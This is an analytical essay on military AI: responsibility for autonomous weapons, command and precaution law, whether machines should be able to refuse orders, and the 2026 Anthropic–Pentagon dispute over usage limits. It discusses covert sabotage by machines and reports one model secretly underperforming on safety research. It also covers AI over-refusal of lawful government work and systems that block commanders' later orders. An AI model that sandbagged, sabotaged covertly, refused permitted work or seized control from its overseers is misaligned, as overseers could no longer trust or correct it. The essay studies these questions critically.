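Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased, and Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. If so, more civilians would die if humans had to make the decision, and parents would surely rather have their child alive than have someone to hold responsible for the child's death. This is a strong argument for using a more accurate machine, but it gives no reason to excuse the officials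 who choose to use it from answering for what it does.

### Prediction and command judgement

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that a machine that predicted very well would still not be exercising command. The OODA loop is Boyd's description of fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson concentrates on orientation, the stage where a person's experience and culture give meaning to what she observes. Machine learning finds regularities in past data, but a commander in a new situation has to find the best explanation for what she sees. She also faces questions that data cannot settle, such as what is worth the lives of her soldiers or when to stop escalating.

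Johnson also doubts that an army can give prediction to machines and keep judgement for people. A program that selects which reports a general sees, or helps write one-page briefs like those in the Iran war, already influences her decisions.

Officers also judge by pattern. Klein (2008) describes field studies in which commanders and other professionals rarely compared lists of options. They used experience to recognise the kind of situation they were in, and this suggested what to do. One such study, *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, drew on interviews with 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents. It identified 183 decisions and found that recognition produced 95% of the courses of action. Recognition can be wrong, as it was when the crew of the Vincennes, which also had Aegis, mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft.

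*Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) argues that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its regularities. A trained model depends on much the same conditions. War between large modern armies is rare and changes quickly, so a general may have as little relevant experience as the model has relevant data.

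Johnson was writing about much weaker models than today's, and the claims about what machines cannot do no longer hold up well, but the point about aims has held up better. A program may correctly predict that a strike will destroy a launcher and kill 15 civilians, but someone still has to decide whether destroying the launcher justifies those deaths. A language model can answer that too, but its answer would reflect values its developers trained into it, and skill at training models does not entitle a company to set the aims of a campaign.

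### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible because she can predict and control what it does. If the machine learns from experience and acts in ways that neither its operator nor its manufacturer could have predicted, blaming either of them seems unfair.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that its behaviour would be unpredictable, and the commander who sent it did not choose the target. The weapon itself cannot meaningfully be punished, because it does not suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, since fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

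Filler replies in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap comes from institutions' choices, not from the technology. Cruise missiles have no intentions either, and the people who order their use remain responsible. The law of war requires commanders to be able to foresee the effects of their weapons reasonably well. Filler argues that commanders who cannot do so for a particular system should not use it, and are to blame if they do.

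People can often predict how many errors a system will make even when they cannot predict which ones, and this answers much of Matthias's argument. Suppose tests show that a weapon misidentifies 1% of its targets, and an official approves it for 2,000 strikes. She can expect about 20 strikes to go wrong, though she cannot know which. It is fair to ask her whether the military benefit justified that number and whether more checks would have reduced it.

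A gap can still remain if she tested the weapon carefully and it failed in a way nobody could have expected. She might then have to explain the failure and compensate the victims' families without deserving blame, as sometimes happens after an aircraft crash. Ordinary weapons also cause such accidents, but distribution shift could make them more common with learned models, and an official could too easily describe a foreseeable failure as a surprise.

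Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Filler warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance while operators who had little practical chance to intervene are held accountable. An operator who approves a target in twenty seconds is easy to blame, although someone more senior probably bought the software and decided how many targets she had to review.

Filler thinks refusing to use AI also carries a moral risk. If a well-tested program would reduce civilian deaths, a commander who prefers a familiar but less accurate method accepts deaths the program would have prevented so that she can feel blameless.

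### What the law asks of a commander

In military usage, command responsibility is very broad. Filler cites US Navy Regulations, under which a captain is responsible for her ship even while she is asleep. The Navy can remove her after a collision she slept through, but a criminal court can't convict her on that basis alone.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if three conditions are met. She must have failed to control those forces properly, known of the crimes or had reason in the circumstances to know, and failed to take reasonable steps within her power to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. The United States is not a party to the statute.

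Article 28 applies to a commander only if someone under her command committed a crime. These crimes generally require intent and knowledge, so a program that mislabels a hospital has not committed one. Prosecutors would need to show that a person used the program to commit a crime, or that the commander committed one herself. The article therefore closes much less of the responsibility gap than its name suggests.

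The duty to take precautions fits these cases better. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol includes duties to verify targets and cancel mistaken attacks. It also requires people who plan or decide on attacks to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm as far as feasible. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. If a reliable program can check a building's use in a minute, an officer with ten minutes to spare may have a legal duty to run it.

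Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, not by what investigators learned later. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic over the destruction of much of northern Norway. The Soviet pursuit he expected never came, but the tribunal found that he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary from what he knew. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties.

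A machine's output is now part of the information available to a commander. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, found no published Australian doctrine on how the reasonable-commander test applies to an AI model's recommendation. Two invented cases show how the test might apply.

### Overriding a correct warning

An officer's target list includes a building labelled as a barracks. The program warns that it is probably a school. She overrides the warning and orders the strike, and the building turns out to be a school.

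The log might show that the warning appeared at 14:02 and that she dismissed it eleven seconds later. It would be hard for her to claim that nothing had raised a doubt. But the log would not prove that she understood the warning, and it might omit a phone call in which a drone crew told her they could see soldiers inside. If she had a reason like that for dismissing the warning, a note written before the strike would be much better evidence of it than an explanation given afterwards.

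Investigators would also need to know how often the warnings were right. If only one in ten was, this one being correct does not show that she should have believed it, though she might still have had a duty to check. With a 10% chance that the building is a school and the same values as before, an immediate strike is worth 9 − 3 = 6 points on average. A check that reliably distinguishes a school from a barracks would prevent the wrongful strike and raise the average to 9, so it is worth making if the delay loses less than 3 points. The law does not use such a formula, but the calculation shows why even a weak warning can justify a check.

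A breach of the duty to verify does not automatically make her a criminal. Under the Rome Statute, the war crime of attacking civilians requires that she intended to attack them. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for a similar crime, so the result could depend on which court tried her. The case against her would be far stronger if the record showed that she believed the warning and struck anyway than if she had dismissed it after many false alarms that day. Even without a conviction, her superiors could discipline or remove her, and her state could be responsible under international law.

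### Accepting a wrong identification

The Cove's article describes a commander who receives a recommendation, with a stated confidence of 0.94, from a model supplied by an ally. She has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for her legal officer's advice. She asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, puts a question to the ally's intelligence staff and authorises the strike. The strike goes well in the article, but suppose it had killed a family in a lorry.

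The article proposes that units record the model used, its stated confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target, and any concerns about the training data. Such a record would show that the commander followed a procedure and asked sensible questions, but not whether the figure of 0.94 was accurate. In the earlier base-rate example, a displayed 90% corresponded to a real chance of about 32% on a road with few hostile vehicles. An investigator would need to know the model's error rate in similar conditions and whether anyone had told the commander about it.

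If she honestly believed that the lorry was a military target, she would normally lack the intent required for the war crime. She could still have breached her duty to verify the target. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that personnel should take reasonable steps to validate a system's output, for example with surveillance from another source, and that past reliability does not guarantee future performance. If she had no other source and only 90 seconds, the more serious fault may lie with whoever fielded the model without local tests or whoever set the time limit.

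Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. A detailed log provides traceability, but it supports accountability only if investigators use it to examine the people who bought the model and set the deadline as well as the person who pressed the button.

The legal standard could also change as more armies use such models. If most competent commanders accept a 0.94 recommendation without another source, doing so may start to look reasonable, whether or not the model is accurate. A commander who rejects a well-tested model's recommendation without giving a reason may start to look careless. Courts would have to decide whether common practice was justified.

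### Fear of blame

Officers have an incentive to defer to a program. An officer who wrongly overrides it is on record as having rejected a correct warning, whereas one who wrongly accepts its output can say that she relied on an approved system, as everyone else did.

Let *q* be the probability that the machine is wrong, as she sees it. Suppose she expects blame *B* for a wrong override and a smaller amount *b* for a wrong acceptance. If she wants to minimise her expected blame, she will override only when *q* is above

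*B* / (*B* + *b*).

Suppose a commander wants to minimise the blame she can expect. If she would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the machine and for wrongly accepting its output, she will override when she is more than 50% sure that the machine is wrong. If she expects nine times as much blame for a wrong override, she will override only when she is more than 90% sure, so she will accept some outputs that she thinks are probably wrong.

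The effect on civilians depends on what the machine recommends. An officer who is afraid to override it will hold fire when it warns that a building is a school, but will strike when it identifies a launcher. Superiors could reduce the pressure to accept its recommendations by scrutinising wrong acceptances as closely as wrong overrides.

This prediction is based on incentives rather than experimental evidence, since the West Point cadets faced no disciplinary board for their answers. Some institutions may create the opposite incentive. An officer whose superiors demand a fixed number of targets each day may expect more trouble for heeding a warning than for ignoring it. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts before Minab were in a hurry to provide targets.

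### When an order and a machine's assessment conflict

A subordinate may receive an order that the machine's assessment seems to contradict. For example, an artillery captain may be ordered to shell a building that her software rates as 85% likely to be a school.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses someone who commits a war crime only if she had a legal duty to obey it, she did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. In 1958 an Israeli military court tried border police who had shot villagers returning home after a curfew, and compared manifest unlawfulness to a black flag flying over the order. Australian law, which Walker-Munro quotes, likewise excuses obedience to an unlawful order only if the person did not know and could not reasonably have been expected to know that it was unlawful.

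An 85% estimate does not make an order manifestly unlawful. The captain can generally presume that an order is lawful, and her commander may have better information than her software has. Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, uses Raz's theory to argue that the whole purpose of an order is to relieve soldiers of weighing the decision again. Soldiers need to disobey only when an order is manifestly unlawful, and Bassok thinks they recognise this through emotion more than legal analysis. A percentage on a screen is unlikely to horrify a soldier, though the order itself may, even if lawyers have approved it.

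But an order replaces only the considerations that the commander was supposed to have taken into account. If he never saw the school estimate, he could not have weighed it, so the captain should report it and ask him to confirm the order. This fits Walker-Munro's view that soldiers should seek clarification of an ambiguous order. Once she has reported the estimate, the commander can no longer claim that he wasn't told about it.

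His reply could settle the matter. If he says a patrol entered the building an hour ago and found only soldiers, she has good reason to obey. If he says he knows it is a school full of children and wants it shelled anyway, the order is manifestly unlawful and she must refuse. A reply of "carry on" is harder to interpret, so she could ask whether he has seen the estimate and what evidence contradicts it, and record his answer.

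If the radio is jammed, she has to decide alone. If no enemy fire is coming from the building, she can hold fire while she sends up a drone or waits for radio contact. If rockets from its courtyard are hitting her troops, the building may have become a military target even though it is a school. She would then have to consider the children who may be inside, how accurate her guns are and whether she can stop the rockets another way, none of which the 85% estimate covers.

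Article 33 covers orders from governments and superiors, and software is neither, so the captain also cannot plead superior orders if she fires only because a program recommended it. The output might still help her show that she made an honest mistake. If her commander had ordered her to follow the program's output, she could point to his order, and he would have to explain why he gave it.

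## Should a military machine be able to refuse an order?

An artillery captain must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to shell a school that she knows is full of children. An army that gives her job to an autonomous gun loses this safeguard unless the gun can refuse too. Amnesty International raises this objection, among others, in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), which says that autonomous weapons cannot "refuse an illegal order". It had earlier made a more precise claim to the UN Human Rights Council, that robots cannot by themselves tell legal orders from illegal ones. The earlier claim has held up better, because language models now refuse many military requests, but alarming words can make them refuse even lawful ones.

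A machine that could tell lawful orders from unlawful ones might refuse the unlawful ones more dependably than a soldier would, because it has no career or reputation to lose. Soldiers hesitate to disobey because they fear a court martial or being thought cowards by their comrades.

### Refusal as a precaution

Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, base machine refusal on the duty to take precautions in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. They argue that a commander may have a legal duty to use a system that can recheck an attack, if the army has one and using it is feasible. They add that such a system must also be able to refuse, much as a team on the ground can call off a raid when the scene is not what the planners expected. One of their examples is a ballistic missile that detects a hospital beside its target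 and destroys itself in flight.

The last step of this argument is the weakest. Article 57 places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and a commander could meet those duties by listening to a warning and reviewing the attack. To justify a veto, one would also have to show that commanders ignore warnings too often. Reports that commanders bypassed alerts before the Minab strike give that claim some support, but a single disputed case can't establish it.

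Programmers would also have to choose which army's rules on refusal to copy. American soldiers must disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German soldiers may also disobey an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. In 2006 the American lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war illegal. The courts rejected his argument, and he left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major who refused to work on software that might support the same war won his case in 2005 on grounds of conscience. A machine has no conscience for a court to protect, so Grimal and Pollard think only one of the usual reasons for disobedience, preventing a wrong, applies to it.

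Their proposed system examines an order in stages. It first checks that the order is authentic. It then asks whether the target is military, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. Next it compares the order with other treaties, national doctrine and the rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person giving it is acting from revenge or fear. If the order fails a check, the system can respond in three ways:

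- **Passive refusal:** it reports the problem and lets the person give a similar order again.
- **Active refusal:** it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar ones.
- **Preventative refusal:** it rejects the order and blocks similar ones.

Grimal and Pollard want the system to reject even a lawful order if it detects human error in the form of a bad motive, which goes well beyond a soldier's duty. But a commander can be furious with the enemy and still choose a legitimate target, and software that infers revenge from the wording of an order could easily be wrong. Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal to the anti-stall software that corrects a pilot's mistake, and acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such software led to the grounding of the whole Boeing 737 Max fleet in 2019. The comparison therefore also shows the danger of a machine overriding a competent person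 because of bad data.

### The nuclear-launch case

Grimal and Pollard test their proposal on a hypothetical nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one authorises a strike. The order reaches a submarine commander, and then all communications fail. The submarine's system confirms that the order is authentic and runs the legal checks. If it calculates that another weapon would achieve a similar result, it should hold the launch until the crew learns more. A system that refused only manifestly unlawful orders might let the same launch proceed, because the International Court of Justice declined in 1996 to hold that every use of nuclear weapons would be illegal.

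Even for a nuclear launch, Grimal and Pollard prefer passive refusal to a veto. The system flags a concern, much like a gut feeling, and the commander can repeat the order. They expect states to keep strategic decisions in human hands, and they want the system to assist an experienced officer without discounting her rank. Passive refusal would help a commander who had overlooked something, but it would not stop one who was determined to launch. A veto would stop that commander, though it would also allow a software fault to disable a country's nuclear deterrent.

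They would also put the check as early as possible, perhaps in the briefcase that accompanies the American president. Once an order has gone out to several sites, one crew may refuse it while another launches.

### How the ethical governor works

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues had already built a prototype of a machine that could refuse. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". Their design includes an ethical governor, a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The governor checks each proposed attack in a fixed order:

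1. **Identification.** The robot must have identified the target with a certainty above the threshold for that mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** The attack must not break any prohibition. Some prohibitions come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the rules of engagement, such as a ban on firing outside a given zone.
3. **Obligations.** At least one rule for the mission must positively require the attack, for example "engage enemy convoys". It is not enough that the law permits it.
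4. **Proportionality.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least other harm. If that harm is still too great for a target of this importance, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot holds fire.

Let *I* mean that the identification is good enough, *F*₁ to *F*ₘ that the attack would break a given prohibition, *O*₁ to *O*ₙ that a given obligation applies, and *H* that the harm is acceptable. The governor permits fire only if

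*I* and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ) and *H*.

One simulation recreated a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters, and its control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property.

In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The programmers had rated the convoy's importance at 2 out of 5, and their table allowed a little civilian harm at that level. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. At level 1 the table allowed no civilian harm, so the governor would have had to find a weapon that spared the taxi or hold fire. The values were invented for the demonstration, but any real version would need someone to write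 a similar table and so decide how much civilian lives count against a military target.

People can override the governor to stop an attack or to force one, but forcing one is harder. A single operator can stop an attack immediately, with a control that Arkin described to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, as "like a big red button". If the governor blocks an attack, two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, must enter codes to override it. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule she would break, and the system then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues regard her as fully responsible from then on, because the robot has become an extension of her. They suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the override for firing, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

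The governor's refusals come from written rules. Arkin and colleagues kept neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical components so that people could inspect and correct those components. But a trained model would now usually identify potential targets, and the governor would not catch a high-confidence mistake such as an ambulance labelled as an armoured carrier.

### Does refusal take away the person's agency?

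Holland Michel argues in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026) that a person has not followed the law just because a machine stopped her from breaking it. To comply in the full sense, she has to be able to choose between obeying the law and breaking it. The machine's refusal removes that choice, so her conduct is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing". The better the machine enforces the law, the less opportunity she has to comply with it deliberately.

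Under the Rome Statute, a person can be guilty of attempting a war crime when circumstances beyond their control prevent it. A commander who knowingly orders an attack on a school may therefore have committed this crime even if the gun refuses to fire. If he believed the school was a barracks, the refusal has saved him from a terrible mistake, and he would seem to have little reason to want the freedom to make it. The children's parents would care even less whether he had complied in the full sense. An open refusal with a stated reason can also give him more control over what he does, because he learns something about the target and can decide again.

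The objection is more persuasive as a warning about habits. Officers who know that a machine will block unlawful attacks may check targets less carefully. Similarly, some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) raises a different worry, that weapons could follow the law of war strictly and still undermine its humanitarian spirit. The law mostly permits force without requiring it, and soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. A machine that refused only unlawful orders would never show that restraint. Arkin's design might make this worse, since its obligations turn permission to fire into a duty. The operator can still spare someone by pressing the stop button, but only if she is watching and has time.

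### Unity of command and enemy deception

Armies place each operation under one commander so that everyone works towards the same end. If guns can refuse, a company may cross open ground expecting covering fire that never comes. Human gunners can refuse too, but rarely all at once. Suppose each of 20 human crews has an independent 5% chance of refusing an order. The commander loses one gun on average and will almost never lose all 20. If the same model controls every gun and has a 5% chance of refusing, the average loss is still one gun, but there is a 5% chance that none fires.

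If all the machines would refuse the same order, that is an advantage when the order is criminal, because the commander cannot look for a more willing crew. When machines refuse a lawful order, much of the damage comes from surprise. A commander who learns during planning that guns will not fire near a school can change the plan or ask someone with authority to review the refusal. Armies already operate knowing that soldiers might refuse criminal orders, and they still maintain unity of command.

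An enemy could also provoke refusals by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries or parking a launcher beside a clinic. Suppose a system refuses five orders in a week because they are unlawful, and enemy tricks cause another 45 refusals. Only one refusal in ten is then justified, and officers will soon learn to override refusals without much thought. The tricks would block lawful attacks at first and later make it easier for unlawful ones to go ahead.

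Enemies can also deceive human soldiers with false red crosses, but an army that ignored every red cross would itself be committing crimes. The sensible response to a suspicious marking is to check it with another sensor or ask a scout. A machine is more vulnerable to this deception in one respect, because an enemy who captures a copy can test it repeatedly until he finds exactly what makes it refuse.

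### Can anyone encode proportionality?

Schieman (2024), who teaches at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following the law of war is much harder than it looks. This is partly because laws range from precise instructions to broad principles, and because they depend on words such as "proportionate", "necessary" and "reasonable". Article 57, for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air, and what it demands depends almost entirely on how strictly one reads "reasonable".

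Laws also have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interprets this as a ban on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which a newcomer would probably not recognise from the wording. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A program that knew only the rule protecting marked ambulances would not recognise that this permission conflicts with the rule's purpose.

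One reply is that a machine only has to act lawfully, so developers could train it on examples of lawful and unlawful attacks without writing the rules into it. Schieman has some sympathy with this but doubts that anyone could be sure what the machine had learned. It might have learned a rule that gives the same answers as "never target civilians" in training but different ones in a new war. Newer language models have weakened the argument about vague words, since they can discuss proportionality fluently and pass exams on the law of war. The argument about applying the law remains stronger, since GPT-4o did very well in such an exam but still chose some civilian targets in simulated wars.

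A machine could refuse only in clear cases, such as an attack on a hospital whose current use a person has recently confirmed, and refer doubtful ones to an officer. This would avoid much of the problem, since the machine would not need a formula for proportionality. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics who think autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from lawful targets have misunderstood the law, which requires combatants not to make civilians the object of attack. If the duty belongs to combatants, a commander can meet part of it by choosing where and when to use a weapon, and the machine's checks become an additional safeguard.

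### May a machine hold fire but never open it?

Many people would accept a machine that can decline to fire but can never fire without an order. Grimal and Pollard include both conditions in their definition of the machines that may refuse, and argue that a malfunction does less harm in a machine that cannot authorise force. The arrangement also makes sense because an army that wrongly held back today can usually strike a building tomorrow, but it cannot undo a wrongful strike, and because using force requires authority that a machine does not have.

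Refusing an order to fire is less reliably the safer choice when a missile may be incoming. Suppose a ship's crew orders its defence system to shoot down an approaching object, and the system estimates a 95% chance that the object is a missile and a 5% chance that it is an airliner. A missile that gets through would kill 50 sailors on average, and shooting down the airliner would kill 200 people. If the interceptor always works, the expected number of deaths is 10 (0.05 × 200) if the system fires and 47.5 (0.95 × 50) if it refuses. Refusing would lead to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of a missile were below 80%.

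Arkin's two-person override would not help much here. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and two officers could hardly read the explanations and enter their codes in that time. For missile defence, one person should be able to overrule a refusal at once, or the system should warn without blocking the shot. Grimal and Pollard concede that their checks might slightly increase the risk to the pilot even in a dogfight.

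The ban on firing without an order also needs careful wording. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. If the rule required a separate order for every shot, it would forbid ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. These defences still act on an order, because a commander has switched them on and set limits on what they may attack.

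A harder case is a system that detects a missile while it is switched off. Judged only by the numbers in the ship example, it should fire, but the commander may have switched it off because friendly aircraft were about to land, and the system may not know that. Friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so a machine that ignored its "off" setting could have been far more dangerous to its own side than to the enemy. A commander who wants faster protection can authorise it in advance. The missile case therefore weakens the ban on firing outside a human authorisation less than it weakens the idea that refusing is always safe.

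The case for holding fire is strongest when a robot is protecting only itself. Arkin and colleagues point out that self-defence cannot justify a robot's use of force, and that a robot can put civilians' lives above its own survival. If it holds fire and the enemy destroys it, the army loses a machine, but soldiers may also die if the robot was covering a platoon.

Preventative refusal also goes beyond withholding force, because a system that locks out other weapons or blocks a commander's later orders controls what other people may do. A right to decline an order does not include this kind of control, which is close to command.

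### Open refusal, queries, partial compliance and sabotage

A machine can fail to comply with an order in several ways, so it makes little sense to be for or against refusal in general. In an open refusal, the system declines at once and gives its reason. The duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders supports open refusal in cases such as an order to shell a school that the commander himself describes as full of children. The commander then knows that the system has refused and why, and he can be held responsible for what he does next.

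In doubtful cases, which are much more common, the system should query the order by pausing, reporting its doubt and asking for confirmation, as the captain should when her software gives an 85% chance that the target is a school. The duty to take precautions supports this. The pause needs a time limit suited to the threat, and the commander has to know beforehand what the system will do if nobody replies. It should normally keep waiting if the target is a fixed building, but a missile defence with a valid order should normally fire.

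A system partially complies when it carries out some of an order and leaves out the rest. If a commander asks for fire on both banks of a river, it might plan for only the near bank and state at the top of the page that it left out the far bank because refugees are camped there. This is acceptable if the commander learns of the omission before he relies on the plan, since half a barrage can be worse than none for troops about to cross. Arkin's governor also partially complies when it substitutes a weaker weapon, so the operator should know that the convoy may survive.

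Silent sabotage means pretending to comply while deliberately doing the job badly, for example by shifting the coordinates so that the shells land in an empty field. The argument for it is that if a machine openly refuses, a murderous commander may just use another weapon. People have admired human saboteurs who deceived such commanders, and a machine that did the same might save many lives in a particular case.

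Allowing military machines to disobey orders through deception would be disastrous as a general policy, because an army could not tell a justified deception from a malfunction, a hacked system or a model that had misread a lawful order. If a machine missed its target on purpose, for example, those shells might have been needed to protect a field hospital. The duty to disobey unlawful orders does not require deception, and precautions against harming civilians depend on accurate information. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this, which is therefore concerning even if some of the model's ethical doubts were justified.

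## Who decides what a military model will refuse, the state or the developer?

A developer influences a language model's refusals through training, and can also use a contract to forbid things the model would otherwise do. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over such limits, and two federal courts reached opposite results under different statutes.

### The 2025 contract and the two limits

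American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these limits applied.

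In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. His objection to surveillance was partly legal, because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing laws were not written for. He also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

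Two episodes added to the Pentagon's distrust. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the Pentagon did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

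A commander should worry more about a restriction the company might waive by phone than about a flat ban in the contract. She can plan without a banned use, but if she might get an exception, her plan depends on whether someone at the company answers and agrees. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy.

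On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

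Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael still required only one change to the contract, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with", according to *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

### The California ruling

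One designation relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin struck this designation down on 27 August.

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic cannot access a deployed Claude Gov model or see what users type. The model stays fixed until a new version replaces it, and that version must first pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers.

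The government argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert hostile acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

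Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it could choose another supplier. The legal-analysis site Lawfare similarly argued that the government could stop using a vendor without invoking extraordinary powers. The ruling protects a developer from punishment for publicly arguing for limits, but does not require the military to accept them.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation relied on the more broadly worded Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. In April three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend this designation. They were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's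 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model to decline certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The majority did not need that claim, because a restriction added in training can also stop a task during an operation. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the Act addresses a supplier's conduct, regardless of motive, according to an AP story on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply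 chain risk*.

The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions a refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This seems to be an incident Lin also discussed, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can block legitimate work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for users with different needs.

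National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. The two courts can both be right about Anthropic's motives, because only section 3252 requires an adversary, but they disagree about whether the government was retaliating, as Lin found and the majority did not.

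### Henderson's dissent and the rehearing petition

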